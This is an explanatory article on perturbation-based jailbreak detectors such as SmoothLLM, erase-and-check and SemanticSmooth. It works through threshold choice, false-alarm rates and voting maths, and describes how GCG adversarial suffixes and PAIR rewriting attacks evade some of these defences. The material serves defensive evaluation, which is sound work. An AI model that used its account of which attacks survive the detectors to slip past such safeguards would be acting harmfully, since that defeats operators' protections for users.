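# Perturbation-based jailbreak detectors: choosing a threshold, and what it costs in false alarms and missed attacks

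## What does a perturbation-based jailbreak detector do, and what does its threshold decide?

A perturbation-based jailbreak detector looks for prompts written to trick a large language model into answering requests it should refuse. It makes several slightly altered (perturbed) copies of each incoming prompt, records how the model's behaviour changes from copy to copy, and reduces the result to a single detection score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the prompt, and the chatbot's operator can block it or send it to a person for review. The threshold determines how many attacks the detector misses and how many legitimate prompts it flags by mistake. Lowering it catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

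### Jailbreaks, and why some of them are fragile

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around those refusals. The American standards agency, NIST (2025), defines it as an attack by the model's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs".

*SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example of a jailbreak. A model declines a plain question about building a bomb, but complies when the same question ends in a string of stray punctuation and half-words, called an adversarial suffix. A search algorithm found the suffix by trying many small changes and keeping those that made a compliant answer more likely. The best-known algorithm of this kind is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient).

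A suffix found by this kind of search tends to work only in nearly its exact form. Robey and colleagues took GCG suffixes that had beaten Vicuna and Llama 2, two open models from 2023, and randomly altered some of the characters. Changing 10% of a suffix's characters reduced the attack's success rate to below 1% for some types of edit. *JAILGUARD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to jailbreaks built on elaborate templates, such as a long role-play scenario around the forbidden question. Attackers craft these prompts carefully or find them through long search, so a minor change can break them, and the model then refuses instead of complying. An ordinary question doesn't depend on its exact wording in this way, so a model asked for the "captial of Austrlia" still answers Canberra.

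Every perturbation-based jailbreak detector relies on some version of the fragility assumption. It holds that small edits change a model's response to an attack much more than they change its response to a benign prompt.

Robey and colleagues' mathematical analysis makes the simplifying assumption that an attack always fails once *k* or more characters of its suffix have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption and found that the success rate declines gradually as more characters change. Their fitted curves for GCG on Llama 2 give a success rate after ten changed characters of about 2% when the changes are scattered and about 10% when they fall in one block. Ten characters is a tenth of the suffix length in their worked example, so these figures are noticeably worse for the defender than the "below 1%" of the earlier work. The curves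 also flatten out above zero, at roughly 1% and 4% respectively. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies, survived edits better than GCG did. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested only models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by present standards.

The assumption that benign requests produce consistent responses when edited can also fail. A request for a short poem can produce a different poem every time, even without edits, so a detector that looks for disagreement between responses may wrongly flag the request as an attack that stopped working when edited. Fragility is better understood as a tendency of certain attack families (groups of jailbreaks made by the same method) than as a property of jailbreaks in general.

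### From altered copies to a decision

The designs differ in detail but share a sequence of steps:

1. Alter. The detector makes a number of perturbed copies, for instance by swapping random characters, deleting words or paraphrasing.
2. Query. It sends each copy to the protected model, or in some designs to a separate safety filter, and collects the results.
3. Compare. It measures how much the responses differ from one another, or checks each response for a refusal.
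4. Combine. It turns these comparisons into one detection score, such as the share of copies that the model refused.
5. Decide. It flags the prompt if the score exceeds the threshold.

Suppose a detector makes ten edited copies of a prompt with an adversarial suffix. The edits break the suffix in eight of them, and the model refuses those eight, so the score is 0.8. Ten edited copies of a question about bread recipes produce no refusals, so the score is 0. Any threshold between 0 and 0.8 separates the two prompts correctly.

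Zhang and colleagues' JailGuard measures how much a model's responses to perturbed copies of a prompt differ from one another. Robey and colleagues' SmoothLLM takes a majority vote on whether the responses to its perturbed copies are jailbroken. Erase-and-check deletes parts of the prompt and runs a safety filter on the shortened versions. Gradient Cuff measures how much small amounts of random noise change the model's tendency to refuse.

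SmoothLLM is strictly a defence rather than a detector, because it returns a response that agrees with the vote. It can still be used as a detector, and *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) compares it with other methods by how often the model refuses the copies.

Part of the appeal of perturbation was that it might cause fewer false alarms for legitimate users. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, introduces these methods after observing that detectors which inspect the prompt itself often misclassify benign prompts as harmful. But a perturbation-based detector also needs a threshold for its scores, and it can still misclassify benign prompts.

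### Twenty prompts and a moving threshold

The invented scores below come from an imaginary detector that has processed ten attacks and ten benign prompts.

| Prompts | Detection scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| Attack | 0.95, 0.91, 0.86, 0.82, 0.77, 0.71, 0.64, 0.55, 0.38, 0.22 |
| Benign | 0.68, 0.52, 0.44, 0.34, 0.30, 0.26, 0.19, 0.14, 0.09, 0.05 |

Attacks mostly score higher than benign prompts, but the two groups' scores overlap. With the threshold at 0.50, the detector flags eight attacks and two benign prompts. Four standard measures describe that result.

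The catch rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of attack prompts that the detector flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags, here 2 out of 10, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Accuracy is the share of all prompts that the detector classifies correctly, here 16 out of 20 (8 attacks and 8 benign prompts), or 80%.

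Moving the threshold changes these figures as follows.

| Threshold | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 60% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| 0.60 | 70% | 10% | 88% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.35 | 90% | 30% | 75% | 80% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 60% | 63% | 70% |

Each row is an operating point, a pair of catch rate and false-positive rate. Further down the table, the detector catches more attacks but also flags more benign prompts. The last step has the worst trade-off, because catching the one remaining attack, at 0.22, means accepting three more false alarms among ten benign prompts.

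Accuracy is 80% in each of the first four rows. A detector that flags no benign prompts but misses four attacks in ten scores the same as one that misses one attack in ten and flags three benign prompts in ten. An operator who sees only the accuracy can't tell the two apart.

Precision has a different problem, which is that it depends on how common attacks are. The table has as many attacks as benign prompts, and real traffic almost certainly does not. If *p* is the share of prompts that are attacks, *C* the catch rate and *F* the false-positive rate, then

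precision = *pC* / (*pC* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

If 2% of prompts are attacks, 1,000 prompts include 20 attacks, and at the same 0.50 threshold the detector flags 16 of them. It also flags 20% of the 980 benign prompts, which is 196. So 16 of the 212 flagged prompts are attacks, and precision drops from 80% to under 8%, although the detector and its threshold haven't changed. Accuracy also becomes even less informative, since a detector that flagged nothing would be 98% accurate.

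*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reports a precision of 0.076 for one real detector at a 2% attack rate, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. That detector checks the record of an AI agent's actions for signs of hijacking rather than perturbing prompts, but the formula needs only the two error rates and the attack share, so it applies to perturbation-based detectors too. Abbasi and colleagues also audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors, in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. Precision measured on test sets like those will look far better than what an operator sees when attacks are rare.

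### Judging the scores without a threshold

Researchers can compare detectors before choosing a threshold by plotting each detector's catch rate against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A good detector's curve climbs steeply at the left, where it catches many attacks with few false positives. Random guessing produces a diagonal line.

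The area under this curve, or AUROC, summarizes it in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt. In the invented table, ten attacks and ten benign prompts make 100 pairs. The six highest-scoring attacks each outscore all ten benign prompts, which gives 60 pairs. The attacks at 0.64 and 0.55 each outscore nine, the attack at 0.38 outscores seven, and the one at 0.22 outscores four. That makes 89 pairs in total, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

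That count doesn't use a threshold, which makes AUROC convenient for comparing scores but a poor guide to how a detector will perform in use. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of how physicians set limits for medical tests, also describes AUROC as the average catch rate over all possible false-positive rates. Most of those rates don't matter in practice. Few operators would run a chatbot that blocked half of its legitimate users, yet the detector's performance at a 50% false-positive rate counts towards the average as much as its performance at 1%.

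Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond AUROC* that some attack families had a high AUROC but a low catch rate once the threshold was strict enough to hold false positives down. They studied detectors that read a model's internal signals instead of perturbing its input, so how often the same gap appears among perturbation-based detectors has to be inferred. The definition of AUROC does allow the gap in these detectors. In the invented table, an operator who tolerates no false positives catches only 60% of attacks, despite the AUROC of 0.89.

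### When the score is wrong and when the line is wrong

A detector that misses attacks may have either of two faults, and they call for different repairs.

Suppose the operator moves the imaginary detector to a new model whose responses vary less, and every score in the table is halved. The highest attack score is now 0.475, so with the threshold still at 0.50 the detector flags nothing, and its catch rate falls from 80% to zero. Halving the scores doesn't change their order, so attacks still score higher than benign prompts in the same 89 pairs, and the AUROC is still 0.89. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 restores the original catch rate and false-alarm rate exactly. This is a threshold failure, in which attacks mostly score higher than benign prompts but the threshold is in the wrong place.

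Suppose that, in the original scores, the two lowest attacks, at 0.38 and 0.22, belong to one family that the edits rarely break. They outscore benign prompts in 11 of 20 pairs, an AUROC of 0.55 for that family. No threshold helps much, and catching both attacks means flagging six of the ten benign prompts. The problem is that the score barely ranks these attacks above benign prompts, so the remedy is a different score, perhaps from another kind of alteration. The overall AUROC of 0.89 does not reveal this problem because the other eight attacks account for most of the pairs.

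SmoothLLM's scores show a similar spread. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) reports SmoothLLM's AUROC on Guanaco-13B, an open model, separately for several jailbreak templates. The AUROC is 0.53, barely better than chance, on a template labelled "distractors" and 0.93 on a variant labelled "distractors negated". No threshold would make SmoothLLM useful against the "distractors" template on that model, at least with the settings behind those figures.

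### The other settings

The detector's operating point depends on the threshold and on other settings, including the number of perturbed copies, the perturbation strength (how much of the prompt each copy alters), the type of alteration and the rule for combining the results. Changing the threshold moves the detector along its existing ROC curve, while changing any of the other settings usually changes the scores and therefore the curve itself.

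Stronger perturbations break more attacks, but they also garble more benign prompts, so benign scores may rise along with attack scores. Robey and colleagues note that changing every character would defeat any attack but leave the model with nonsense to answer. The number of copies limits the scores a prompt can receive. If the score is the share of ten copies that the model refused, it can take only eleven values, so thresholds of 0.51 and 0.59 flag exactly the same prompts. Because the edits are random, a prompt that scores near the threshold may also pass on one attempt and fail on the next, especially with few copies.

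SmoothLLM has three such settings: the number of copies, the percentage of characters altered, and a voting margin, which Robey and colleagues set to one half by default. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* lists the default settings of RA-LLM, another detector that counts refusals, as 20 copies, a dropping rate of 0.3 (the fraction of the prompt removed from each copy) and a threshold of 0.2. With 20 copies, that threshold corresponds to four refusals. In a detector that makes ten copies and alters a tenth of the characters, the same threshold would correspond to two refusals, and the edits would damage each copy much less.

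## How do the number and strength of perturbations move the trade-off?

Stronger perturbations break more attacks but also do more damage to benign prompts. Adding more perturbed copies mainly makes the result less random, which helps only if the edits already break the attack in most copies. SmoothLLM is a clear example of both effects because its voting rule is simple enough to work out by hand and several groups have measured its effect on ordinary prompts.

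### SmoothLLM's three settings

Three symbols stand for SmoothLLM's settings: *q* for the percentage of characters altered, *N* for the number of copies and γ for the voting margin. Robey and colleagues run the defence in five steps:

1. Make *N* copies of the prompt and randomly alter *q*% of the characters in each. A swap replaces characters at scattered positions, a patch replaces one continuous block, and an insertion adds random characters at scattered positions. The edits can fall anywhere, because the defender doesn't know whether the prompt contains an adversarial suffix or where it starts.
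2. Send every copy to the model.
3. Judge each response as jailbroken or not jailbroken.
4. Compare the share of jailbroken responses with γ.
5. Return one response, picked at random from those that agree with the vote.

SmoothLLM works by breaking the attack in most copies of a prompt and then returning one of the refusals. If jailbroken responses win the vote, it returns one of those instead. When SmoothLLM is used as a detector, its score is the share of copies refused. It flags a prompt when that share reaches 1 − γ, so raising γ lowers the detector's threshold.

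The effect of γ on benign prompts depends on the judge. For GCG attacks, Robey and colleagues count a response as jailbroken if it contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry". By that rule, a helpful answer about bread recipes counts as jailbroken, wins the vote and reaches the user. The vote therefore separates answered prompts from refused ones, and with a higher γ, fewer stray refusals can block a legitimate prompt. For PAIR attacks, they use Llama Guard, which classifies text as safe or unsafe. A harmless answer then counts as not jailbroken, so γ makes little difference to a benign prompt.

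Raising *q* makes an attack less likely to survive in any one copy, but it also worsens answers to benign prompts.

Raising *N* makes an attack less likely to pass if it survives in few copies, and more likely to pass if it survives in most. For benign prompts, extra copies tend to improve the returned answer slightly, but each one requires another call to the model.

Raising γ forces an attack to survive in more copies before it passes, and lowering γ lets attacks pass with fewer surviving copies.

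### Working out the vote

Suppose an attack survives each perturbation with probability *p*, independently of the other copies. With ten copies and γ at one half, it needs at least six jailbroken responses to win, because five out of ten does not exceed one half. The probability of winning is the sum of the binomial terms

C(10, *t*) *p*ᵗ (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵗ

for *t* from 6 to 10, where C(10, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of ten. An attack with *p* = 0.3 wins about 5% of the time, and one with *p* = 0.7 wins about 85% of the time. With a single copy the figures would be 30% and 70%, so voting has made the fragile attack much weaker and the robust one stronger.

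The next table adds a benign prompt that the model mistakenly refuses in 5% of copies, under the refusal-phrase judge. All three rows use ten copies.

| Outcome | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with *p* = 0.3 passes | 5% | 0.2% | under 0.001% |
| Attack with *p* = 0.7 passes | 85% | 38% | 3% |
| Benign prompt gets a refusal | under 0.01% | 1% | 40% |

A high γ can stop even the robust attack. But at γ = 0.9, all ten copies must produce an answer, so a single mistaken refusal blocks the benign prompt.

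These figures assume that an attack survives each edit independently, which is reasonable for repeated random edits of one prompt but not for a collection of attacks. For a collection, the average survival rate is not enough to predict how well voting will work. Suppose attacks survive in 30% of copies on average. If every attack has *p* = 0.3, the vote lets about 5% of them through. If instead 30% of the attacks survive every edit and the rest survive none, the vote lets 30% through, however many copies it uses.

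Ties also matter because they count as failed attacks, so with two copies an attack has to succeed on both. Robey and colleagues found that using two copies with 10% of characters swapped cut GCG's attack success rate (the share of attacks that obtain a jailbroken response) from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna, and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. Part of this large reduction, which takes one extra query, comes from the tie rule.

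### What the guarantees let a defender compute

SmoothLLM's guarantee gives the probability that the vote defeats an attack with an adversarial suffix. It assumes the suffix is *k*-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if and only if at least *k* of the suffix's characters are changed.

The calculation has two stages. The first finds α, the probability that one copy changes at least *k* suffix characters. It depends on the lengths of the prompt and the suffix, on *q*, and on the small chance that a random replacement is the same as the original character. The second applies the vote:

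defence success probability = Σ C(*N*, *t*) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from *t* = ⌈*N*/2⌉ to *N*.

Here *t* is the number of copies in which the attack fails. The sum starts at half of *N*, rounded up, because a tie favours the defender.

In Robey and colleagues' attacks on Llama 2, the average prompt has 168 characters and the average suffix has 96. With these lengths and *k* = 5, swapping 5% of the characters changes eight positions, and their formula gives α of about 51%. With ten copies, the defence then succeeds about 66% of the time. Swapping 10% changes sixteen positions, raises α to about 99% and makes success practically certain. Adding copies at the lower strength wouldn't have helped. Two copies succeed more often than ten, at 76%, because ties count as successes and are more common with two. A defender using this formula should therefore first choose a *q* that breaks the attack in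 well over half of the copies, then add copies.

Because real attacks weaken gradually, Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the sharp cut-off with a (*k*, ε)-unstable assumption, under which an attack with at least *k* changed suffix characters succeeds with probability at most ε. When ε is zero, such changes always defeat the attack, as they did under the sharp cut-off. The voting formula stays the same, but α is now at least (1 − ε) times the probability that *k* or more edits fall in the suffix.

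Their worked example targets 95% defence success against GCG on Llama 2. They set ε = 0.05, and attack success on their fitted curve falls below that level at *k* = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 10% of characters swapped, they recommend ten copies. The formula requires only two, which give more than 99% defence success, while one copy falls just short of the target.

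The weak point in this procedure is that it takes ε from a fitted curve that averages over many suffixes, while the guarantee concerns a single suffix. The average can be 5% even if a few suffixes survive almost any edit, and no number of copies will stop those few. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that ε needs checking for each attack type and model, and that their fitted curves may not apply to other combinations.

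Neither guarantee covers false alarms, because both formulas have terms for the suffix, the edits and the copies but none for a benign prompt. Kumarappan and Mehrotra mention weighing security against false-positive rates as a use for their framework, but the certificate covers only security. A defender who relied on the guarantee alone would keep raising *q*, because the guarantee doesn't account for the damage to legitimate prompts.

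### What happened to ordinary tasks as *q* rose

In Robey and colleagues' tests, altering 5% of characters was enough to halve GCG's success rate on both Vicuna and Llama 2. With swaps and more than six copies, the rate fell below 1%. The other side of the trade-off is nominal performance, meaning how well the model does on ordinary tasks with the defence switched on. The table shows how 20-copy voting affected accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and OpenBookQA (elementary science).

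| Benchmark and model | No defence | Swap, *q* = 2% | Swap, *q* = 5% | Patch, *q* = 2% | Patch, *q* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA, Llama 2 | 76.7% | 69.2% | 64.3% | 72.6% | 70.3% |
| PIQA, Vicuna | 77.4% | 70.7% | 66.1% | 73.2% | 71.9% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama 2 | 33.8% | 32.2% | 24.8% | 31.6% | 25.6% |
| OpenBookQA, Vicuna | 33.1% | 30.6% | 23.2% | 31.4% | 25.8% |

PIQA offers two answers per question, so guessing scores 50%. Llama 2's drop from 76.7% to 64.3% therefore removes almost half of its advantage over guessing. OpenBookQA offers four answers, and at *q* = 5% both models score about the same as guessing. Robey and colleagues describe the defended and undefended scores on OpenBookQA as particularly close, which is accurate at 2% but not at 5%. They say the same of a third benchmark, ToxiGen, but the undefended models score only 51.6% and 52.9% there at telling toxic statements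 from harmless ones, so their scores have little room to fall.

Using more copies recovered some of the lost accuracy. On PIQA with 5% swaps, Llama 2 scored 55.1% with two copies, 62.1% with ten and 64.3% with twenty. Patches lowered accuracy less than swaps because they leave most of the prompt intact, but they also stopped fewer attacks. With two copies and *q* = 10%, GCG attacks on Vicuna succeeded 39.8% of the time against patches and 13.9% against swaps.

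In 2023 Robey and colleagues wrote that SmoothLLM's robustness was "not at odds with nominal performance". In their 2024 revision, they called the trade-off small but "non-negligible". They added results on InstructionFollowing, a benchmark of instructions with checkable requirements such as writing in lower case. Performance on it fell roughly linearly as *q* rose, and they consider the drop manageable up to *q* = 5%.

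Very high *q* can even make the defence look worse against attacks. With four copies or fewer, *q* = 20% sometimes produced a higher attack success rate than lower strengths. The model often replied that the question was a string of unrelated words, and the refusal-phrase judge counted that reply as a jailbreak. For several of the main comparisons, Robey and colleagues tried a range of values for *q* and *N* and reported the combination that stopped the most attacks, but an operator has to choose the settings before seeing the attacks.

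The same perturbation strength can nearly eliminate one type of attack while leaving another about half as successful as before. At *q* = 5% with ten copies, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 58% to 1%, but reduced PAIR's only from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4.

Robey and colleagues also tried a variant with γ = (*N* − 1)/*N* that sometimes answers the original prompt. It matched the undefended model on InstructionFollowing at every *q* they tested, with attack success rates similar to the standard version's. They say the model answers the original prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak, but that would let through every attack that the edits had just stopped. The low attack success rates make sense only under the opposite rule, in which the model answers the original prompt when it has answered every edited copy.

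### When one vote is enough to flag a prompt

Erase-and-check uses a much stricter voting rule, flagging a prompt if a safety filter judges the full prompt or any shortened version of it harmful. In its simplest form, described in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), it creates the shortened versions by removing one token (a word or piece of a word) from the end of the prompt, then two, and so on up to a maximum *d*.

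This rule gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on attacks being fragile. Suppose the filter flags a plain harmful request, and an attacker adds a suffix of at most *d* tokens. One of the shortened versions is then the plain request, so erase-and-check must flag the attack. A majority vote wouldn't guarantee this, because only one version is certain to match the original request. The guaranteed catch rate is the filter's catch rate on plain harmful requests. It was 92% when Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 test prompts when they used DistilBERT, a small language model they had trained for the task. The guarantee covers only added text, not attacks such as PAIR that rewrite the request.

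False alarms accumulate under this rule. If a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of benign texts and its errors on 20 versions of a prompt are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5%. Real versions share most of their words, so the errors are correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, the filter would wrongly flag all 20 versions of a few prompts and none of the others, and the overall rate would stay at 0.5%. The real rate is usually between these two figures.

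Kumar and colleagues tested erase-and-check on 520 safe prompts written by ChatGPT. With the Llama 2 filter, the false-positive rate was below 3% at every maximum erase length up to 30 tokens. With the DistilBERT filter, it was below 2% on a subset of 120 prompts.

Kumar and colleagues also tested a mode that guards against text inserted anywhere in the prompt, which requires checking many more versions. The DistilBERT filter flagged no safe prompts when it erased nothing, and 1.7% of them (two of 120) when it erased up to 10, 20 or 30 tokens. Going from 10 to 30 tokens added no false alarms, as one would expect if the errors were strongly correlated. DistilBERT had also been trained on shortened safe prompts labelled as safe. The Llama 2 filter had not, and its accuracy fell faster as the number of versions grew. They stopped testing it at 12 tokens because both accuracy and running time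 were getting much worse.

RandEC, a randomized version, reduces the number of checks by testing only a sample of the shortened prompts, but it gives up the guarantee. With a maximum length of 20 and a sample of 30%, it caught more than 90% of attacks that Kumar and colleagues optimized against the DistilBERT filter. Its false-positive rate should be no higher than the full method's, because the filter has fewer chances to make a mistake.

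Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) report a much larger effect on benign prompts in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. Erase-and-check cut Vicuna's InstructionFollowing accuracy from 46.8% to 22.9%, a loss they attribute to false positives. Erase-and-check doesn't alter the prompt the model finally answers, so a drop of that size implies that it blocked roughly half of the benign instructions. The choice of benign prompts may explain the gap between studies, since a filter that correctly passes safe prompts written by ChatGPT may still misjudge fragments of more complicated instructions.

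### Keeping the meaning while changing the words

Ji and colleagues' SemanticSmooth rewrites the prompt instead of making random character edits. A language model corrects the prompt's spelling, changes its verb tenses, substitutes synonyms, or translates, summarizes, paraphrases or reformats it. As in SmoothLLM, the protected model responds to several rewritten copies, and a majority vote decides which response to return.

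The type of rewriting determines how strong the perturbation is. Spelling correction barely changes a well-written prompt, but it replaces much of the gibberish in a GCG suffix. Summarizing changes more. It can remove the fictional story that a PAIR attack wraps around a harmful request, but it can also remove details that a legitimate user needs. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose a rewriting for each prompt, rewarding the network when the model refused attacks and when the model answered benign prompts correctly.

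Their results on Vicuna show the trade-off. The attack columns give attack success rates, so lower is better. AlpacaEval measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the model's answer to an older model's.

| Alteration | GCG | PAIR | InstructionFollowing | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 0% | 46% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
| Spelling correction only | 14% | 52% | 42.9% | 81.9% |
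| Summarizing only | 4% | 28% | 29.1% | 63.1% |
| Random choice of rewriting | 8% | 44% | 30.7% | 68.2% |
| Learned choice of rewriting | 2% | 20% | 44.2% | 84.4% |

A single fixed rewriting still trades usefulness against stopping attacks. Spelling correction preserves usefulness but lets half of the PAIR attacks through, while summarizing stops more of them and reduces usefulness much more. The learned choice does better on both because it varies the rewriting by prompt, favouring summarizing and reformatting for attacks, and spelling correction and tense changes for benign prompts.

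To do that, the network has to recognize which prompts look like attacks before any voting. Ji and colleagues trained it on GCG attacks, PAIR attacks and InstructionFollowing prompts, then tested it on different examples of the same three kinds, so those columns show how it performs on familiar material. The AlpacaEval result and the drop to 26% for AutoDAN, an attack absent from the training data, are better evidence that the benefit extends further. Ji and colleagues claimed "state-of-the-art" robustness in the preprint's abstract, but "strong" robustness in the abstract of the conference version (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2025).

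### Damaging a prompt and then repairing it

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that randomly alters characters or words in copies of the prompt to break the attack, then applies one of SemanticSmooth's seven rewritings to each copy to make it readable. If the model answers most of the copies, it then answers the original prompt. Otherwise the user gets one of the refusals. Because the model answers the original prompt and not an altered copy, answers to benign prompts should lose no quality, so the main risk to legitimate users is a mistaken refusal.

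Lin and colleagues compared all four defences on the same models. The table shows attack success rates and InstructionFollowing (IF) accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Qwen2.5, a newer open model. In the last two rows, the choice of rewriting is learned.

| Defence | Vicuna GCG | Vicuna PAIR | Vicuna IF | Qwen2.5 GCG | Qwen2.5 PAIR | Qwen2.5 IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
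| None | 95.2% | 98% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 32% | 61.6% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 6% | 34.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 19.8% | 12.0% | 24% | 31.3% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2.2% | 22% | 35.4% | 2.4% | 14% | 56.2% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 0% | 20% | 36.7% | 1.0% | 10% | 58.0% |

SmoothLLM and erase-and-check roughly halve the models' accuracy on benign instructions, which agrees with Ji and colleagues' earlier findings. Disrupt-and-Rectify has the best accuracy of the four, but its lead over SemanticSmooth is small, about seven of the benchmark's 541 instructions on Vicuna. The benefit of disruption is clearer when both methods choose rewritings at random, with accuracy on Vicuna of 30.5% for Disrupt-and-Rectify and 25.2% for SemanticSmooth. Erase-and-check still stops the most PAIR attacks, so an operator who cared only about PAIR would prefer it despite the loss of accuracy.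 These tests use attacks prepared against undefended models, and attacks adapted to each defence can succeed more often.

Lin and colleagues also found that the type of edit matters as much as the amount. With ten copies and 10% disruption, character edits held GCG's success rate to 3–10% but left PAIR's at 72% or more. With word edits, PAIR's success rate fell to 50–60%, but GCG's rose to 17–26%. Their method mixes the two types because the defender doesn't know which attack is coming.

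Attack success was more sensitive to the perturbation strength *q* than to the number of copies *N*. Against GCG on Llama 2 with *q* at 5%, at most 1.0% of attacks succeeded with two copies and at most 0.8% with ten. Two copies took 1.6 seconds per prompt and ten took 7.7 seconds, so the extra copies added about six seconds but very little protection against this attack.

Their paper also gives a general condition for smoothing defences. To succeed with probability at least 1 − ε, it is enough that the model refuses a single altered copy with probability

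α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / (2*N*)).

Here ε is the chance that the whole vote fails, whereas Kumarappan and Mehrotra's ε applies to one copy. For ten copies and 95% success, the condition requires α of about 0.89. The exact binomial calculation shows that 0.70 is enough, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight. A defender who used their condition to set *q* would disrupt prompts more than necessary, which would make the system worse for legitimate users.

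## How can a threshold be set to a chosen false-positive rate?

An operator can hold false alarms near a chosen rate by scoring a set of benign prompts and setting the threshold so that only the permitted share of them scores higher. This requires no examples of attacks. The rate in use will differ from the target by chance, and the difference can be large if the operator has scored only a few hundred prompts. Other ways of choosing a threshold have different aims and can produce very different thresholds from the same scores.

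### Four rules and four thresholds

In the formulas below, *C* and *F* are the catch rate and false-positive rate at a given threshold, and *p* is the share of prompts that are attacks.

| Rule | Choose the threshold that | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | maximizes *pC* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) | Labelled attacks and benign prompts, in realistic proportions |
| Best balance (Youden's index) | maximizes *C* − *F* | Labelled attacks and benign prompts, in any proportions |
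| False-positive budget | is the lowest with *F* ≤ α, where α is the highest acceptable rate | Benign prompts only |
| Lowest expected cost | minimizes *pm*(1 − *C*) + (1 − *p*)*aF*, where *m* is the cost of a missed attack and *a* that of a false alarm | Labelled attacks and benign prompts, the attack frequency and both costs |

Suppose a detector has scored ten attacks and twenty benign prompts, with these invented results.

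| Prompts | Detection scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| Attack | 0.96, 0.93, 0.89, 0.85, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.62, 0.51, 0.43 |
| Benign | 0.78, 0.69, 0.58, 0.55, 0.47, and fifteen scores below 0.40 |

The operator sets a false-positive budget of 5%. For the cost rule, they expect 2% of real traffic to be attacks and count a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm. Each rule gives a different threshold. The last column gives the cost per 1,000 prompts, counting each false alarm as 1.

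| Rule | Threshold | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy | *C* − *F* | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 0.80 | 50% | 0% | 83% | 0.50 | 100 |
| 5% false-positive budget | 0.70 | 60% | 5% | 83% | 0.55 | 129 |
| Best accuracy | 0.60 | 80% | 10% | 87% | 0.70 | 138 |
| Best balance | 0.40 | 100% | 25% | 83% | 0.75 | 245 |

Zhang and colleagues chose JailGuard's threshold for best accuracy, but the most accurate threshold depends on the proportion of attacks in the labelled set. A third of the prompts here are attacks. If the operator reweighted the same scores so that attacks made up 2%, the most accurate threshold would rise from 0.60 to 0.80, because most errors would then be false alarms.

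Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, showed that Youden's index has a built-in cost ratio, even though its formula contains neither the attack frequency nor any costs. Maximizing the index gives the same threshold as minimizing expected cost when a missed attack costs (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much as a false alarm, where *p* is the fraction of prompts that are attacks. If 2% of prompts are attacks, that ratio is 49 to 1. Few operators would choose that ratio deliberately, and it changes whenever the attack frequency does.

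There are also several ways to define "balance". *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation*, a paper on medical tests, lists Youden's index alongside a rule that picks the point on the ROC curve closest to perfect detection, minimizing (1 − *C*)² + *F*². On the invented scores, thresholds of 0.50 and 0.60 tie under that rule, while Youden's index is highest at 0.40.

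The cost rule is the only one of the four that requires the operator to state how bad each error is, but the threshold it gives can depend heavily on that judgement. In the example, the best threshold stays at 0.80 until a missed attack is weighted about 16 times as heavily as a false alarm, then drops to 0.60, and drops again to 0.40 above a ratio of about 37. If an operator can only place the ratio somewhere between 10 and 50, any of the three thresholds could be the best one.

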